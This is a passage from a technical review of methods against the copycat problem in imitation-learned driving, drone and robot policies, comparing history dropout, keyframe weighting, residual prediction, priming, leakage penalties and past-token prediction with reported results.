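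Lee got a much larger improvement without changing the training. He added a safety program that keeps nearby obstacles in memory for 15 seconds and corrects the policy's commands. If the drone makes no progress for five seconds, the program turns it toward its next waypoint and pushes it forward for a second. The program also enters its own command into the policy's input as the last command. Lee included the push so that the drone would not stay at rest if the policy copied its last command.

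With this program, success rose from 21.1% to 52.2% for the first-round policy and from 15.6% to 45.6% for the one with state dropout. Much of the gain came from avoiding trees, so the result doesn't show how much the push contributed. The first-round policy's crashes fell from 72.2% to 22.2% of missions, but some of the avoided crashes became timeouts, which rose from 2.8% to 23.3%.

### Different comparisons

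To test whether dropout solves the copying problem, researchers need to compare a policy without the history, one with the full history and one with history dropout. De Haan et al. and Wen et al. trained all three. The other trials of history dropout lack a comparable version of at least one.

Every version of the ChauffeurNet policy used dropout, so the effect of dropout alone is unknown. Bansal and colleagues trained on about 26 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of driving, and tested five versions in simulation. All five worked well in 20 scenarios with stop signs and 20 with red lights, but they might have done so without dropout.

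They also removed the stop signs from 20 scenarios and compared the final policy's behavior with and without them. It behaved correctly every time, which is good evidence that the sign itself made it stop, since everything else stayed the same. But the final policy's training also included penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, as well as altered recordings in which the car had drifted off course, and any of these might have contributed. Stop signs are also easy to detect in the policy's drawn map, so it may have needed little help to learn about them.

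Dropout alone did not teach the policy to recover from mistakes. When the car started away from the center of its lane, the version with only dropout recovered in none of the 20 scenarios. The versions that also learned from the altered recordings recovered in at least half of the scenarios, and the final version recovered in all of them. In those recordings, the car's past positions lead away from the lane while the correct next positions lead back, so continuing the past movement gives the wrong answer. The final version drove much better than the simplest one, although it predicted ordinary expert driving less accurately.

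The policy trained with state dropout succeeded in five more missions than the second-round policy, but it also had another round of data. Only the dropout policy succeeded in 19 missions and only the second-round policy in 14, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee also trained a third-round policy on the same data as the dropout policy with every input always visible, but he gave some of its training examples more weight, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. He trained each version once, and a different random seed might change their ranking.

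Malyshau compared a version of Cortex that receives its previous keys with dropout to the standard version, which never receives them. The comparison tests whether adding the keys with dropout is better than leaving them out, but it can't measure how much self-lock the dropout prevented, because it didn't include a version that always receives the keys.

He ran the version with dropout for 20 episodes and the standard version for two batches of 20.

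| Measure | With previous keys and dropout | Standard, first batch | Standard, second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the highest waypoint reached | 5.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Got through the opening section | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Episodes with a kill | 17 | 19 | 19 |
| Deaths | 16 | 15 | 18 |

The version with dropout falls between the two standard batches on progress and deaths, and slightly below both on the other measures. If two versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 17 and 19 episodes with a kill would occur about 60% of the time. The test therefore gives no reason to add the previous keys, but it doesn't show that they hurt performance when training uses dropout.

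## Trials of changing the training objective or the weight of examples

Action masking and history dropout change the policy's input. Other methods keep the history and change the training loss. They give some examples more weight, add a second prediction task, or penalize the network for retaining the previous action. A newer method does the reverse and trains the policy to predict its past actions.

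### More weight where the action changes

Copying fails only on the steps where the expert's action changes, and those steps are rare. In their 2021 paper, Wen and colleagues call them *keyframes* and give them more weight in the loss. (BPP's key frames are something else, past images that the policy receives as input.)

Suppose a car waits at a red light for six steps and then drives for four. A policy that copies the previous action is wrong only at step 7. A policy that reads the traffic light from the image is wrong at steps 3 and 9, because the light is small and hard to read. If every step counts equally, training favors the copier, whose loss is 1 rather than 2, even though it would never leave the light. If step 7 has any weight above 2, the copier has the higher loss. With a weight of 5, for example, its loss is 5 and the other policy's is still 2.

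The method finds such steps without human labels:

1. Train a small network $\psi$ to predict the expert's action from the expert's past actions alone.
2. Compute its error on each example, $\text{APE}_t=(\psi(a_{t-1},a_{t-2},\dots)-a_t)^2$.
3. Train the policy to minimize

$$\sum_t f(\text{APE}_t)\,\big(\pi_\theta(o_t,\dots,o_{t-H})-a_t\big)^2,$$

where $f$ gives more weight to examples with larger errors. It can be a step function, with one weight for the least predictable examples and another for the rest, or a softmax, which raises the weight smoothly.

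Keyframe weights can help even when the expert knew something the policy can't observe because, unlike weights based only on the policy's observations, they also depend on what the expert did next. In the game-key example, the odds of keeping the key down were 19 to 9 when the picture showed "up". If each release counts $W$ times, the odds become 19 to $9W$, and the policy releases the key once $W$ exceeds about 2.1.

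Too much weight also does harm. When the picture also shows "down", the odds for "down" are 171 to 1, so a weight above 171 would make the policy release the key even then. Wen and colleagues saw a related failure in driving, where very large weights made the policy neglect ordinary frames and sometimes fail to stay in its lane. They also warn that a demonstrator's random errors are hard to predict, so they would get extra weight.

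They tested the method in dense traffic on the NoCrash benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator. The table gives the percentage of routes completed, averaged over three trained policies.

| Policy | Speed reading given | Speed reading withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Current and six past frames | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| The same, with keyframe weighting | 43.4 | 36.8 |
| The same, with DAgger (120,000 queries) | 35.2 | 28.3 |

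When the policy had a speed reading, adding past frames made it worse, and keyframe weighting only brought it back to the level it had without them. Past frames were useful when the policy had no other way to judge its speed, and in that case the weighting added 11 points.

The errors on held-out recordings help explain the gain. With the speed reading, the plain policy with past frames was less accurate than the single-frame policy on keyframes and more accurate on other frames, as expected of a policy that copies its previous actions. Keyframe weighting lowered the error on keyframes and raised it slightly on other frames.

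When the policy had no speed reading, weighted training lowered the error on both kinds of frame. It also reached a lower unweighted training loss than plain cloning, even though plain cloning directly minimizes that loss. Plain cloning had therefore settled on a poor solution, so at least part of the problem in this case was optimization rather than missing information.

Three standard alternatives for choosing which steps to weight all did worse than equal weights. With the speed reading, a general-purpose detector of changes in a time series reached 28.7%, and extra weight for rare actions reached 20.3%. Boosting, which adds weight wherever the policy itself makes errors, reached 3.0%.

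On three simulated robots with camera images, the softmax version raised the reward over plain cloning from 740 to 951 in Hopper, from 615 to 819 in HalfCheetah and from 614 to 769 in Walker2d. The policies' actions also became less predictable from their past actions, but they remained more predictable than the expert's. (Lee's drone policy with extra weight on some examples used the same idea.)

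### Predicting the change in action

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, split the policy into two branches. The memory branch receives the observation history and learns to predict how much the expert's action changes, $r_t=a_t-a_{t-1}$. The policy branch receives the current frame and the memory branch's internal features $m_t$, and predicts the action itself:

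$$\phi^*=\arg\max_\phi\,\mathbb E\big[\log P_\phi(a_t-a_{t-1}\mid o_t,\dots,o_{t-H})\big],$$

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\,\mathbb E\big[\log P_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,m_t)\big].$$

The second loss doesn't adjust the memory branch. Otherwise the policy branch could train the memory branch to pass on the previous action.

The authors want $m_t$ to contain what the history adds about the current action for someone who already knows the previous one. They express this as conditional mutual information and derive a lower bound:

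$$I(m_t;a_t\mid a_{t-1})\;\ge\;H(r_t\mid a_{t-1})-H(r_t\mid m_t).$$

The data determine the first term on the right, so training only has to reduce the second term, which is the uncertainty about the change that remains once $m_t$ is known.

This doesn't rule out copying. Storing the previous action in $m_t$ doesn't improve the left side, but it does lower the term that training reduces. In the game-key example, a picture that shows "up" indicates a change only if the key was down before. The lowest possible loss for predicting the change is 0.215 nats from the picture alone and 0.119 nats from the picture and the previous action, so training encourages the memory branch to keep the previous action.

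Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can't guarantee the removal of information about the previous action from $m_t$, and they measured how much remained. A small network predicted the previous action from $m_t$ with a mean squared error of 0.075, compared with 0.048 from the corresponding features of a plain cloned policy.

They also tested for copying by changing the history. In recorded moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, they replaced every past frame with a copy of the current one, which made the car seem to be standing still without changing the scene in front of it. The plain policy switched to stopping in 40.9% of cases, the policy with keyframe weighting in 23.0% and the two-branch policy in 16.2%.

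This test gives better evidence that a policy is copying from camera images than the predictability of its actions does, because it changes the history while keeping the current frame fixed. But identical frames don't show how other vehicles are moving, so some of the stops could be justified.

The two-branch policy completed 52.0 of 100 routes on NoCrash in dense traffic with the speed withheld, compared with 34.1 for plain cloning from the same history. It also completed more routes than plain cloning in dense traffic in new weather (19.0 compared with 6.0) and in a new town (25.7 compared with 15.3).

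The researchers then changed one part of the design at a time.

| Version | Routes completed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Memory branch predicts the change in action | 52.0 |
| Memory branch predicts the previous action | 47.0 |
| Memory branch predicts the current action | 41.3 |
| Policy loss also trains the memory branch | 45.0 |
| Memory branch alone, without the policy branch | 0.0 |
| Plain cloning | 34.1 |

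The second row is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation. A memory branch trained to predict the previous action should give the policy the shortcut that the method is meant to remove, yet this version completed 13 more routes than plain cloning. Its scores varied by about five routes between training runs, so it may be no worse than the full method. Much of the improvement seems to come from giving the current frame its own branch.

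### A first guess from the latest frame

Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, emphasize the current frame in another way, which they call *priming*. One network makes a rough guess at the action from the latest frame only. The main network receives that guess along with the whole history:

$$\zeta_t=g_\phi(o_t),\qquad \hat a_t=f_\theta(o_t,\dots,o_{t-H},\zeta_t).$$

Both networks learn to predict the expert's action with the usual loss. The other network's guess gives the main network no new information, because it is based on the latest frame, which the main network also receives. Nothing prevents the main network from copying the previous action, so the method relies on the guess being an easier shortcut.

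A small experiment shows that a redundant input can make such a difference. The researchers trained a network on points from the curve $1.5x^5+2x$, with a little noise, for $x$ between 0 and 1. In that range, $1.5x^4+2x$ fits nearly as well. They then tested the network between 1 and 2, where the curves separate. Its error was 0.24 with $x^5$ as an extra input and 9.06 with $x^4$, and in the second case it followed the wrong curve almost exactly.

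They argue theoretically that networks early in training behave much like linear functions of their inputs, so they rely on whatever input offers a simple way to reach a low loss. The proof concerns a simplified model of training, so the evidence for driving policies has to come from tests.

The results for priming and residual prediction can be compared directly because both papers use the same 100 hours of recordings and the same NoCrash routes, withhold the speed, and report identical scores for the methods they share. The table gives results in dense traffic in the training town. A timeout means the car ran out of time without a collision, often because it never restarted after a stop.

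| Method | Routes completed out of 100 | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 13.1 | 11.1 |
| History, plain cloning | 34.1 | 36.1 |
| History dropout | 35.6 | 20.3 |
| Target-conditioned adversary | 31.2 | 35.3 |
| Average of predictions with and without history | 41.7 | 15.0 |
| Keyframe weighting | 41.9 | 24.8 |
| DAgger, 150,000 queries | 42.7 | 23.0 |
| Priming | 49.3 | 12.0 |
| Residual prediction | 52.0 | – |

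The policy given only the current frame rarely got stuck, but it couldn't estimate its speed and often crashed after accelerating too long. Priming had about as few timeouts and completed almost four times as many routes. The difference between priming and residual prediction is within the variation between training runs.

Averaging did as well as keyframe weighting, although it does not specifically address copying. But the content of the guess matters. When the first network also received the whole history, the primed policy completed only 37.1 routes and had 28.9 timeouts.

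The earlier keyframe results don't belong in this table because plain cloning without a speed reading completed 25.7% of routes in that study and 34.1% here. That difference is almost as large as some of the methods' gains.

Priming assumes that the designer knows which part of the input is most informative. Wen and colleagues note in their conclusion that a poor choice of this part can make the policy worse.

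The GABRIL method can get this knowledge automatically from human gaze. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested it on Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. The method needs gaze recordings, and it assumes that the player doesn't look at the misleading input. That holds for a digit at the edge of the screen, but it would not hold in driving, because drivers have to look at the road, and the road's movement between two frames reveals the car's last action.

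### Measuring and penalizing leakage

Seo and colleagues define *leakage* as a dependence between the policy's action and the expert's previous action that remains once the expert's current action is known. Without leakage,

$$a^{\text{policy}}_t\perp a^{\text{expert}}_{t-1}\mid a^{\text{expert}}_t.$$

In the game-key example, the key was still down one frame earlier in 5% of the frames in which the expert's key is up. If the policy tends to choose differently on those 5% than on the other 95%, information about the previous action is leaking into its choice.

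Their method, Past Action Leakage Regularization (PALR), applies the same condition to the network's features $\varphi_t$, since an action computed from features without leakage can't have any either. It adds a penalty to the cloning loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{BC}}+\alpha\,\text{HSCIC}(\varphi_t,a_{t-1}\mid a_t).$$

HSCIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion, is built on a *kernel*, a function that scores the similarity of two values. Among examples with similar current actions, it tests whether examples with similar features also tend to have similar previous actions. More exactly, it is the squared distance between the joint distribution of features and previous actions and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

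$$\big\|\mu_{\varphi,a_{t-1}\mid a_t}-\mu_{\varphi\mid a_t}\otimes\mu_{a_{t-1}\mid a_t}\big\|^2,$$

where each $\mu$ represents a distribution by an average in the space that the kernel defines. With a suitable kernel, the distance is zero only if there is no leakage.

The target-conditioned adversary of Wen and colleagues aims at the same independence but must learn to detect the leak. The HSCIC penalty is a formula evaluated directly on each batch of examples, so it needs no adversary or alternating training. Its estimate still depends on the kernel and the batch, and like the adversary, it also penalizes legitimate uses of older frames.

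Seo and colleagues compared their penalty with the other methods on a scale from 0 to 100. The simulated robots had no velocity readings. The last row gives results for a lane-following task in CARLA with camera images.

| Task (readings given) | Plain cloning | Keyframe weighting | Priming | Residual prediction | Adversary | Leakage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (2) | 32.5 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 20.2 | 31.9 | 42.0 |
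| Hopper (4) | 47.7 | 45.7 | 45.3 | 32.6 | 36.9 | 58.4 |
| Walker2d (2) | 53.0 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 15.8 | 63.1 | 79.8 |
| Walker2d (4) | 63.2 | 77.4 | 79.2 | 25.4 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| HalfCheetah (2) | 74.1 | 64.3 | 61.5 | 63.9 | 78.2 | 86.4 |
| HalfCheetah (4) | 68.4 | 55.7 | 45.5 | 59.0 | 69.9 | 79.1 |
| Ant (2) | 56.3 | 54.9 | 51.7 | 44.1 | 51.1 | 59.6 |
| Ant (4) | 64.4 | 48.6 | 58.2 | 48.6 | 57.7 | 64.6 |
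| CARLA lane (3) | 52.5 | 66.6 | 58.2 | 25.3 | 57.1 | 72.9 |

The leakage penalty has the highest mean in every row, though it ties with plain cloning in Ant with four readings. Residual prediction, which did best on NoCrash, has a lower mean than plain cloning in all nine rows. Keyframe weighting and priming have lower means than plain cloning in seven.

Residual prediction ranked first on NoCrash but last on lane following, so success on NoCrash is weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere. The two sets of scores don't directly contradict each other, because the lane-following trial used a different task and different recordings, and kept the image network fixed during training.

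The comparison with plain cloning favors the leakage penalty, because the researchers tuned the penalty's weight $\alpha$ by running the resulting policies in the environment, and plain cloning has no such setting to tune. They tuned the adversary the same way. They write that nobody has a good way to choose $\alpha$ from recordings alone.

They also describe keyframes as steps with highly predictable actions, the reverse of the original definition. This may only be an error in the text, but if the experiments used the same definition, the keyframe column doesn't test the original method.

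In Walker2d, leakage kept falling as the penalty weight $\alpha$ rose in steps from 0 to a million, but the highest score didn't come at the lowest leakage. A strong enough penalty evidently also removes information the policy needs.

### Training a policy to predict its past actions

Torne and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their finding that the actions of diffusion policies are less predictable from past actions than the expert's. They regard this as a failure to use the past, and they train the policy to predict the actions already taken along with the coming ones:

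$$\hat a_{t-k},\dots,\hat a_{t+h}=\pi_\theta(o_{t-k},\dots,o_t).$$

This is called past-token prediction. The robot carries out only the new actions, but the predicted past actions can also help select which sequence to use. The policy can draw several candidate sequences and keep the one whose past actions best match what the robot really did. Drawing five candidates instead of one raised success by about 5% on three difficult tasks.

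When the policies predicted the actions from all 16 past steps, their own actions became about as predictable as the expert's. The researchers also tested the method on four real-robot tasks that require memory, such as counting scoops. Its success rate averaged 70%, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies that received the history but did not predict past actions almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

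Low predictability doesn't prove that a policy ignores its past actions. In a made-up example, an expert's action drifts by about 0.01 per step, so predicting it from the previous action gives a squared error of 0.0001. A diffusion policy that copies its last action and adds random noise of about 0.03 gives an error of 0.0009. The ratio of the expert's error to the policy's is 0.11, far below 1, even though the policy only copies. A policy trained on demonstrations by several people could also have a low ratio if it switches between their styles.

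Torne and colleagues trained regression and diffusion policies on the same three tasks with the same demonstrations, so the difference in predictability between them is due to the type of policy. Across their six simulated tasks, adding history clearly lowered the success of diffusion policies but not of regression policies. Copying alone is a difficult explanation for this result, because history did the most harm to the policies that showed no sign of copying.

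How much a policy gains from information about the past depends on the task. On two long simulated tasks that require memory, past-token prediction brought success close to 100%, while diffusion policies without it stayed below 30% with or without history. On some of the standard tasks, policies without history were already competitive. A method that removes information about past actions might do well on those tasks but badly on the long ones.

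Other parts of the training explain some of the reported gain. In a retest, Agarwal and colleagues note that all their policies with long histories already predicted past actions, as the original diffusion policy did, yet some still failed. Torne and colleagues had also trained the image encoder with a short history and then frozen it, which they say saved memory and time. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing the encoder contributed to success, either by itself or together with past-token prediction, except on the task of pushing a block away and back.

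The amount of data matters too. Agarwal and colleagues propose choosing a history length at random for each training step. In one version, 80% of the steps use the full length and the rest use a shorter one. This resembles history dropout, except that it always removes the oldest observations. When demonstrations were scarce, policies trained on varied lengths succeeded 1.25 to 2 times as often as the best policies trained with a fixed long history, and about as often as the best trained with a short one. In that setting, predicting only a few past actions worked better than predicting all of them.

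None of these studies applies a leakage penalty to a diffusion policy, so it is unknown whether removing past actions would harm one. Chuang and colleagues' experiment with the memory branch comes closest to the reverse test. Their driving policy, trained by ordinary regression, copied its past behavior but improved when one of its branches learned to predict the previous action.
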